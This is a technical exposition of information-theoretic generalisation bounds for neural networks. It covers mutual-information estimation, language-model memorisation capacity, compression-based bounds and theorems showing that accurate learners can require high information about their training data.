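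Averaging over thousands of such pairs does not help, because every estimate is biased upwards. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that the bias in the information is inversely proportional to the number of runs. The bound depends on the square root of the information, so its bias falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs. Reducing it from 0.3 to 0.01 would take about 25,000 runs. The bias is smaller for real networks, because a pair contributes exactly zero when the predictions on it never change.

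Hellström and Durisi suggest that this overestimation may explain why the estimated bound is large early in training, when the generalisation gap is tiny. Harutyunyan and colleagues point instead to membership attacks, which can succeed even on models that generalise well. On that view, one really can tell from the predictions which examples were in the training set. Repeating the early epochs with many more runs would help to distinguish the two explanations.

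### Why I(S;W) is out of reach

For a two-class problem, a pair of predictions and a coin flip have eight possible combinations, so 30 runs are enough to estimate at least roughly how often each occurs. Counting frequencies is useless for the weights of ResNet-50, which are millions of numbers and differ in practically every run. After 40 runs on 40 different training sets, each combination of training set and weights has occurred once, so the estimated mutual information is log 40, or 3.7 nats, whatever its true value.

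Without assumptions about the distributions, no estimator can show from a modest number of training runs that I(S;W) is large. Suppose that 1,000 runs on fresh training sets give 1,000 different pairs of training set and weights. The results would almost certainly look the same if the pairs had been drawn at random from a fixed list of 50 million, since the chance of a repeat is only about 1%. But I(S;W) would then be at most log(50 million), or 17.7 nats. The runs alone therefore cannot show that I(S;W) is above about 18 nats, even if it is infinite.

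A generalisation guarantee needs an upper bound on the mutual information, which is even harder to get from samples. A network could store its training set in the last digits of its weights, in a code that looks like random noise. Ruling this out requires some knowledge of how training produces the weights, such as the distribution of the noise in SGLD.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) shows how much it matters whether the distribution of the learned parameters is known. The paper covers objectives that depend on a whole set of examples at once, such as the average of only the largest losses. For logistic regression with Gaussian noise added to the parameters, the distribution has a known formula, and the information bound reduces to one-dimensional integrals. There is no such formula for a vision transformer trained on CelebA, a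 collection of celebrity photographs, so the researchers trained it repeatedly and estimated the information from the distances between neighbouring results. They call the combined estimate a proxy rather than a bound, because the individual estimates can be biased and combining them need not give an upper limit. The proxy was also much larger than the measured generalisation gap.

### Why not use a test set?

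The most obvious objection to prediction-based and loss-based bounds is that they need extra labelled data, which could be used to estimate the error directly. The ResNet-50 experiment with 20,000 training images used a supersample of 40,000 labelled images and 40 training runs to obtain a bound of 16%. With 20,000 held-out images, a practitioner could train the network once and estimate its error rate to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. That estimate would apply to the particular network trained, whereas the bound applies to an average over many possible networks.

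This is a sound argument against using these bounds to measure performance. The bounds have no advantage with small samples either. The margin of error grows to 16 points with 75 held-out images, but a supersample for 75 training images also sets aside 75 for testing. The bounds also don't help when new data differ from old, which is when a test set is least reliable.

The usual reply is that the bounds can be used to test explanations of generalisation. If networks generalise because they retain little information about their training data, the amount they retain should be small enough to imply a useful limit on the gap between training and test error. A theory that implies only that the error rate is below 100% explains very little. The amount of information should also rise when generalisation fails.

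Hellström and Durisi found that their loss-based bounds stayed accurate with randomised labels and across different widths, depths and learning rates. The bounds thus pass Zhang and colleagues' random-label test, but they were almost certain to, because when a network makes no training errors, the information in the loss differences is proportional to the test error, whatever causes the errors. The bounds' agreement with the test error therefore doesn't explain why a network trained on true labels makes few errors.

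Researchers can learn more from a bound calculated from the training procedure, without held-out losses, because it could fail the test. The SGLD bound is one example. Its value is 0.45 for a gap of 0.02, so the noise in training explains only a small part of how well ResNet-50 generalises. Compression-based bounds also need no test set, so a developer with little data could train on all of it.

### How much a language model can memorise

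Estimating a prediction-based bound takes dozens of training runs, which is rarely practical for a large language model. The storage capacity of such models is easier to study. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens (the units of text a language model reads), drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits and each sequence 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no sequence helps to predict another.

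A language model can also compress data, encoding a sequence to which it assigns probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits. If a trained model encodes a training sequence in 100 bits instead of 704, it must have stored 604 bits about it. Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger data sets and added up these savings for each, until the total stopped rising at what they call the model's capacity. Capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits do not add capacity.

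Later measurements vary more. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the method to LoRA, which freezes a model and trains small matrices added to it. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, the adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, depending on their size and position. Training all the weights of the same model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000, so a short run underestimates capacity. An adapter on a frozen random network stored 0.71 bits per parameter, and also training a single multiplier on the network's outputs raised this to 3.23.

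Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured a much lower figure of about 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer transformers. Their models memorised one random label for each four-token input, whereas Morris and colleagues had theirs predict every token of a sequence. This difference, or the training settings, may account for the lower figure. For factual knowledge, Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, with the lower end from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on artificial facts. Capacity thus seems to be a few bits per parameter at most, but the measured value varies between experiments.

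### From capacity to a guarantee

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hold 5.4 billion bits, or 3.7 billion nats. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 in an error rate allows 0.005 nats per example. If the model is full, the guarantee therefore requires about 750 billion independent examples. The other measurements of capacity give the following figures for a model of the same size:

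| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Nats in the full model | Independent examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Ye, random labels | 0.785 | 0.8 billion | 160 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, artificial facts | 2 | 2.1 billion | 420 billion |
| Morris and colleagues, random text | 3.6 | 3.7 billion | 750 billion |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights trained | 3.95 | 4.1 billion | 820 billion |

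These are extrapolations, since the random-text figure comes from models with at most 20 million parameters. That figure implies about 500 examples per parameter, whatever the model's size. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 1.15 million parameters on a language model with 1.5 billion. It stored 2.0 bits per parameter, or 1.6 million nats in total, and the amount was still rising when training ended. Even this small adapter would need about 320 million fine-tuning examples for the same guarantee.

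For a model that has memorised as much random text as it can, the measured capacity is a lower limit on I(S;W). The weights may hold more information about the training data that never shows in the predictions, and I(S;W) includes that too.

Ordinary text is different because a model can predict much of it without having stored the particular passage. Morris and colleagues separate the information a model contains about the process that generates the text from the information it contains about its own training sample. Only the second kind, which they call unintended memorisation, corresponds to I(S;W) for a fixed data distribution μ. A model could learn that Paris is the capital of France from almost any large sample of web pages, so the presence of this fact in the model reveals almost nothing about which pages it was trained on.

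In models trained on web text, unintended memorisation rose with the size of the data set until the model reached its capacity, then fell as the model began to generalise. The average training passage also became harder to tell from a new one by its loss. For a model with 1.56 billion parameters, an attack based on loss had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which guessing gets 0.5) of 0.96 with 19 million training passages of 64 tokens. With 171 million passages, the score was 0.55.

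A model with spare capacity does not necessarily memorise its training data. Song and Ye trained transformers on division modulo a prime number and found that some models with ample capacity to memorise the training set generalised immediately instead. They attribute this to gradient descent's tendency to reach whichever solution is faster to learn. The training objective also affects how much a model memorises. Tan and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model the correct answers, with a form of reinforcement learning that only rewards the model's own attempts. At equal accuracy on three-digit addition, models trained with supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples.

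The amount of information in a full model is therefore a poor guide to the amount in a normally trained one. But measured memorisation cannot replace the mutual information in the theorem, because it includes only what can be detected in the model's predictions, and the bound requires an upper limit on all the information about the training data in the weights.

It is also unclear what counts as an example. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. If that model had memorised as much as it could and every token were an independent example, the bound would be 0.026. But each token depends heavily on the ones before it. If the independent units are instead documents of 1,000 tokens each, there are only 15 billion examples, and the bound is 0.82. Even documents are not fully independent, since web pages often contain text copied from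 other pages.

### Bounds for compressed language models

Researchers have obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models by making the models compressible. Suppose that someone fixes a code for models before seeing the data, and that the trained model takes C bits in this code. The code acts as a prior that gives the model a probability of at least 2^(−C). For a loss between 0 and 1 and n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

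gap ≤ √([C log 2 + log(1/δ)]/(2n)).

This is a PAC-Bayes bound in which the divergence from the prior is the code length. By the golden formula, the average code length in nats is also an upper bound on the mutual information between the training set and the compressed model. Computing the bound requires one training run and no test data.

The approach grew out of work on image classifiers. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bound in this line of work in 2017, for a three-layer network with random weights trained on MNIST. Zhou and colleagues then used standard compression methods to obtain a non-vacuous bound for ImageNet classifiers.

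Compressing a language model to 4 bits per parameter is not enough if the examples are whole documents. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the code is 6 billion bits, slightly more than the model's estimated capacity, so a gap of 0.05 would again take over 800 billion examples. Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models in 2024 with far more drastic compression, according to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025). They restricted LoRA training to a small subspace so that a short code could describe the result. They also mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution, because log-loss otherwise has no upper limit. With a 10% weight on the uniform distribution and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss on any token is at most 13.1 nats.

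Those bounds treated documents as the examples. In a second paper from 2024, Lotfi and colleagues counted tokens instead, without assuming that they are independent. At each position they compared the loss on the actual token with the expected loss given all the preceding text. For any model fixed in advance, this difference averages zero whatever text came before, and Azuma's inequality limits how far a sum of such differences can drift. Counting tokens makes n much larger, but the resulting guarantee covers new continuations of the contexts in the training text, which is weaker than a guarantee for entirely new documents.

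If each token counts as a sample, moderate compression can give a useful bound, but only for models that are small relative to their data. For a loss between 0 and 1, with 2 billion training tokens and 4 bits per parameter, the formula gives a bound of 0.26 for a model with 100 million parameters and 0.83 for one with a billion. Bounds of this kind grow with model size, even though larger models usually predict better from the same data.

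*Requential Coding* (2026) largely removes this problem with a code based on training data that models generate themselves. For models of different sizes trained for one pass over 2 billion tokens, its bounds and the true test loss improve together as the models grow. Bounds from ordinary quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, were competitive only for small models trained on a lot of data for their size, even under the idealised assumption that quantisation does not harm the model's predictions. The researchers also suggest that the certified gap will vanish with scale if the trend continues. Extending the trend to 15 trillion tokens would be a long extrapolation, since that is 7,500 times as much data as they used.

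All these guarantees apply only to the compressed model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* stresses that such bounds may not hold for the original network. In *Requential Coding*, the model with the short code is a student that learns from generated text, while the test losses in the comparison come from models trained normally on real text. A developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the student or show separately that the original model performs at least as well.

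## Problems where accurate learning requires high information

The bounds for ResNet-50 may be loose because researchers overestimate how much information the network retains, in which case better analysis could tighten them. But theorists have found learning problems in which the output of every accurate learner must contain a lot of information about its training data, so better analysis could not reduce the estimate to a small value.

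A learner can be accurate on any single data distribution by ignoring its training set and always returning the best parameters for that distribution, in which case the mutual information is zero. Each of these theorems therefore assumes that the learner is accurate on every distribution in a family, and shows that its parameters have high mutual information with the training data on at least one of them.

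### Threshold classifiers

If the correct labels follow a threshold rule (1 at or above some point and 0 below it), fewer than 50 examples are enough to learn it with an error rate below 1/4 with 99% confidence, no matter how many possible inputs there are.

Bassily and colleagues show that, with N possible inputs, every learner that always returns a threshold with no training errors must reveal at least on the order of (log log N)/n² bits about its n training examples on some distribution. Their argument is simplest for a deterministic learner and N = 2^k. The learner receives n − 2 copies of the lowest input and one copy of a higher input i, all labelled 0, and one copy of a still higher input j, labelled 1. It must return a threshold above i and no higher than j. Its answers can be written in a table with a row for each i and a column for each j.

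Some row or column of this table contains at least k/2 different thresholds, which can be shown by repeatedly doubling the number of inputs. Each doubled table contains two smaller ones on its diagonal, one with only low thresholds and one with only high thresholds. The most varied row of the low table crosses the most varied column of the high table at an entry that is either a high threshold, which is new to the row, or a low one, which is new to the column. Each doubling therefore adds a value to the row or the column.

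If the varied line is a row, the hard distribution gives most of its probability to the lowest input and divides the rest between that row's i and the values of j that lead to different thresholds. When the training set contains i once and one of these values of j once, the returned threshold identifies that j. For a learner that ignores the order of the examples, this happens in about 9% of training sets. With 64-bit inputs, identifying j gives 5 bits of information, or less than half a bit on average over all training sets. The guaranteed information grows without limit as N increases, but it is tiny for any number format in use.

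*A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) extends the result to all learners, including those that make training errors or return other kinds of classifier. For any learner, any n and any number K, there is a data distribution such that, for every reference distribution Q, at least 1/16 of training sets give either D(P(W|S)‖Q) above K or an error rate above 1/4. Q may depend on the data distribution, so it can be P(W). If the learner's error rate stays below 1/4 on 99% of training sets, the divergence must exceed K on at least 5% of training sets. I(S;W) is the average of this divergence when Q is P(W), so it is at least K/20, and K can be arbitrarily large.

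The proof uses Ramsey theory, which shows that any large enough structure contains regular patterns. In this case, the pattern is a set of inputs on which the learner's predictions depend almost entirely on the order of the training inputs and not on their values. An accurate learner has to switch from predicting 0 to predicting 1 somewhere, so its probability of predicting 1 jumps at one of the training inputs. If that input moves, the jump moves with it, so the output reveals where the input is.

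This argument works only if the number of possible inputs, N, is enormous, because the guarantee depends on N only through a logarithm applied n times. For 64-bit inputs, the guarantee is vacuous even with two examples. Livni and Moran call the mild dependence on N perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) extends the theorem to every class with infinite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner when examples arrive one at a time.

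The difficulty disappears if the input distribution is known. The learner can then choose from 100 thresholds, fixed in advance, that divide the inputs into roughly equally likely groups, and its choice reveals at most 4.6 nats. The difficulty also disappears for CMI, since a threshold classifier's predictions can reveal at most 8.6 nats, as shown earlier. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) shows that some learner with the lowest possible training error has a conditional divergence of at most log(2n), or 7.6 nats for 1,000 examples, which gives an error bound of order (log n)/n.

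### Gradient descent in high dimensions

Conditioning on a supersample does not help in stochastic convex optimisation. Here the parameters w are a point in a ball in d dimensions, and the loss on each example is a convex function of w, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The loss is also Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most a constant times the distance w moves. When the number of examples n is much smaller than d, some parameters with the lowest training loss can have a high population loss, so uniform convergence over the class fails. Yet well-tuned gradient descent has an excess risk of order 1/√n in any dimension, and no algorithm can guarantee a better rate for every distribution. This makes the setting a simple model of networks with more parameters than examples.

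*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* contains a problem in which the generalisation gap of gradient descent shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, but the information bounds do not shrink at all. Each example z is a list of d = 2n² numbers, all zero except for a single 1 in a random position, and the loss is minus the weight in that position of the parameter vector w. For 100 examples, d is 20,000. Gradient descent starts at zero and ends with a weight of about 0.1 in each position that occurs in the training set and zero elsewhere. The training loss is therefore about −0.1 and the population loss is almost zero, so the gap is about 0.1, or 1/√n.

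An observer who knows both examples in a pair can identify the training example in about 99.5% of pairs by checking which one has a non-zero weight. The CMI is therefore close to its maximum of n log 2. For this loss, the CMI bound is √(8 × CMI/n), or about 2.35 for every n, even though the loss always lies between −1 and 1. Measuring each pair separately or using only the losses does not improve the bound, because a loss of −0.1 identifies a training example as clearly as the weight does.

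The paper uses a different problem, in about 1.5n² × 2ⁿ dimensions, to show that imaginary Gaussian noise in the final weights cannot hide the training set if the noise is of equal size in every direction. Each example is a list of fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1. With n = 20 training examples, each list has about 630 million positions, and about 600 of them are 0 in every training example. The loss is chosen so that gradient descent gives these positions a weight of size 0.005 and keeps the others much closer to zero. A new example almost certainly has a 1 in at least one of the 600 positions, so the pattern of weights reveals which examples the learner used.

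Noise with a standard deviation of 0.00004 in every position already raises the loss by about 0.5, because there are so many positions. But the weights that reveal the training set are 125 times larger than this noise. Any noise small enough to leave the loss nearly unchanged therefore leaves the pattern readable. The information bound plus the price of the noise stays above a constant for every noise level, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution, while the true gap is of order 1/√n. The paper leaves open whether the same happens with smooth or strongly convex losses. (A strongly convex loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction.)

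### From one algorithm to every accurate learner

Other algorithms reach the same rate as gradient descent, and one of them might have revealed less. Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, showed that none can keep I(S;W) independent of the dimension. For every learner that reaches an expected excess risk of ε with n examples, there is a distribution on which, up to logarithmic factors, I(S;W) is at least of order

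d/(ε⁵n⁶).

The sum of the information about each example separately has the same lower limit. At ε = 1/√n, the limit is d/n^3.5, and the resulting bound on the gap is √d/n^2.25. Ignoring constants, the bound becomes useless when d reaches n^4.5, or about 30 trillion for 1,000 examples.

Livni's problem is easier than the general one, which makes the conclusion stronger. The loss is the squared distance between w and z, where z has d entries of 1/√d or −1/√d. Any learner whose training loss is within about 1/n of the minimum also has an excess risk of about 1/n. For some distribution, the parameters it learns must contain on the order of d/n nats of information about the training data, so the information bound is of order √d/n. With 1,000 examples, this bound is useless once d reaches about a million. Uniform convergence, the older theory, gives a bound of order 1/√n on the generalisation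 gap for the same problem in any dimension. It therefore succeeds where the information bound fails, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues' experiments might suggest.

The proofs use fingerprinting, a technique from privacy research. Suppose each of the d coordinates has its own small, unknown bias. A learner must then rely on the training data in each coordinate, which makes its output slightly more similar to every training example than to a new one. This difference is too small to detect in one coordinate, but it adds up over many.

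Livni's theorem covers learners that add noise, so it limits what SGLD and the Gibbs posterior can achieve. The information bounds for these two methods need not contain d, but Livni points out that in this problem the noise or the temperature must grow with d to keep the information low, which raises the training loss.

A large I(S;W) could still come from a learner that copies only one example, since one example contains up to d bits. In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) therefore studied CMI, to which each example contributes at most one bit. They constructed problems in which every learner that achieves excess risk ε with high probability on all distributions has a CMI of at least order 1/ε² on at least one distribution. For strongly convex losses, the CMI is at least of order 1/ε. In both cases, the best learner needs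 the same order of examples, so the CMI bound on generalisation error is a constant at that sample size.

Extra data tighten the CMI bound only slowly. Ignoring constants, an excess risk of 0.05 requires about 400 examples. A learner that used only 400 examples would keep its CMI at about 400 as the training set grew, but the bound on the generalisation gap would not fall to 0.05 until the set reached 160,000 examples. Attias and colleagues also show that measuring the information in each pair separately has the same limitation, and that someone with access to the model could recognise a constant fraction of the training examples while rarely mistaking a new example for one of them.

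### Loss differences

*An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* proves that accuracy also requires large conditional mutual information for loss differences, the smallest quantity in the chain from weights to losses. The theorems about weights do not settle this case. The paper includes computer-checked proofs of its main results.

In its ridge regression problem, each example z has d entries, each 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, and the loss is half the squared length of w minus the inner product of w and z. The w with the lowest training loss is the mean of the training examples. With 1,000 examples in 64,000 dimensions, each example makes up a thousandth of this mean, so its loss is about 0.001 lower than that of a new example. Random overlaps with the other examples change the loss difference within a pair by only about 0.0002, so the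 sign of that difference almost always reveals the coin flip that chose which of the two to train on.

The true gap is 0.001, but the usual bound is 2.35, which is the length of the loss's range, 2, multiplied by √(2 log 2). In 10 dimensions instead of 64,000, the random overlaps have a standard deviation of about 0.014 and hide most of the difference. The information per pair is then about 0.0025 nats and the bound is 0.14, although the gap is still 0.001.

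The theorem covers linear predictors with weights in the unit ball and a smooth convex loss with a non-zero slope at zero, such as logistic loss. It holds with or without a suitable regulariser (a penalty on the size of the weights), provided the dimension is at least 32n, where n is the sample size. If a learner achieves an expected excess risk of ε on the whole family, using the smallest sample size that allows it, then there is a distribution on which the loss differences reveal on the order of n bits. The generalisation gap is still at most of order 1/√n for any learner that keeps its weights in the ball.

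The constant in "on the order of n bits" is small. For ridge regression with a linear loss, the guaranteed minimum is about 0.0004 bits per pair. The theorem therefore proves that the bound does not shrink to zero as n grows, but not that the bound is vacuous for every accurate learner. It is vacuous in the example above because each pair contributes almost a full bit.

Adding noise to the loss differences does not make the bound useful. Noise the size of the excess risk still leaves a constant fraction of a bit of information per pair. In the example, reducing the total to about one bit requires noise of about 0.027, 27 times the gap.

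### Projection, quantisation and stability

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, reply that the problem comes from measuring the information in all d coordinates. They project the trained weights onto a few random directions, round the result, and measure the CMI of this compressed version. Their bound adds a distortion term, which is the difference between the generalisation gaps of the original and compressed models. On the problems constructed by Livni and by Attias and colleagues, the bound shrinks like 1/√n. The method also works for some non-convex problems, but there the bound shrinks more slowly, like n^(−1/4).

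Ridge regression shows why so much compression is possible. The gap for given weights w is the inner product of w with the difference between the training mean and the population mean. Random directions chosen independently of the data preserve this inner product on average, however few there are. A few rounded numbers can therefore have the same expected gap as 64,000 weights while containing very little information about which examples the learner used.

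However, the compressed model may predict badly. Sefidgaran and colleagues conclude that good generalisation does not require memorisation, because for every learner there is another that does not memorise and has a comparable generalisation gap. Attias and colleagues prove that a low population loss does require memorisation in their problems. Both are true, since a model can have a small gap and a high error. Where accuracy requires memorisation, the compressed learner cannot be accurate on every distribution.

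Another reply is to change the scale of the bound. In ridge regression the mutual information is large but the loss differences are tiny, so a bound that multiplies the information by the range of the loss greatly overstates the generalisation gap. Replacing the range with the root-mean-square loss difference, 0.00102 in the example, gives a bound of 0.0012. This is looser than the bound of 0.00102 that holds without any mutual information term, because the gap is an average of signed loss differences and cannot exceed their root mean square.

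Wang and Mao answered the gradient-descent counterexample with a bound scaled by stability, meaning how much the loss changes when one training example changes. With 100 examples and a single 1 in each, replacing an example changes the loss on any other by at most about 0.1, which is the right size for the generalisation gap. Here too the improvement comes mostly from the change of scale, because uniform stability alone gives the right rate. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues trace the weakness to the KL divergence, which depends only on ratios of probabilities and not on how far apart the parameters are, so two learned weight vectors that differ by a millionth can count as completely different. They also derive bounds from the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the distance between parameters.

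### How far the constructions apply to neural networks

The theorems require many more dimensions than examples, but the number of dimensions required has fallen sharply. The table gives this number for 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, ignoring unknown constants.

| Source | Learners | Information that stays large | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* | Gradient descent | CMI of weights and of losses | 5 billion |
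| The same, with Gaussian noise | Gradient descent | I(S;W) and CMI | About 10^15,061 |
| Livni | All with excess risk of order 1/√n | I(S;W) | About 10^21 |
| Attias and colleagues | All that are accurate with high probability | CMI of weights | About 27 billion |
| *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* | All with weights in the unit ball that are accurate on average | Loss differences | 1.6 million |

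The figure for Attias and colleagues uses the n² log n requirement that the loss-difference paper attributes to them, while Sefidgaran and colleagues quote n⁴ log n. The last figure, 1.6 million, is close to the 1.65 million parameters in Zhang and colleagues' Inception network.

However, d is also the number of independent coordinates in each example, and a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers. If these numbers were independent random signs, ridge regression on 50,000 images would reveal only about 0.015 nats per pair. A network is not a linear predictor, and its weights far outnumber its inputs, so it is unclear whether d should be the number of inputs or the number of weights.

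The distributions are also worst cases, constructed or chosen to suit the learner, so the theorems do not show that a network trained on photographs has a high I(S;W) or CMI. They do show that accuracy and a small generalisation gap do not by themselves imply low information, so a proof that networks retain little information must use some property of natural data or of training. Low information also cannot be the general reason models with more parameters than examples generalise, since ridge regression generalises well without it.

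The choice of loss also matters, because the ridge example depends on many tiny differences between training and test losses. Under 0–1 loss, a non-zero difference is never tiny, and by the exact formula for zero training error, the information can't be large if the test error is small. Under cross-entropy, a network may be slightly more confident about every training image than about new ones. The loss differences could then reveal nearly every coin flip even if the gap were small.
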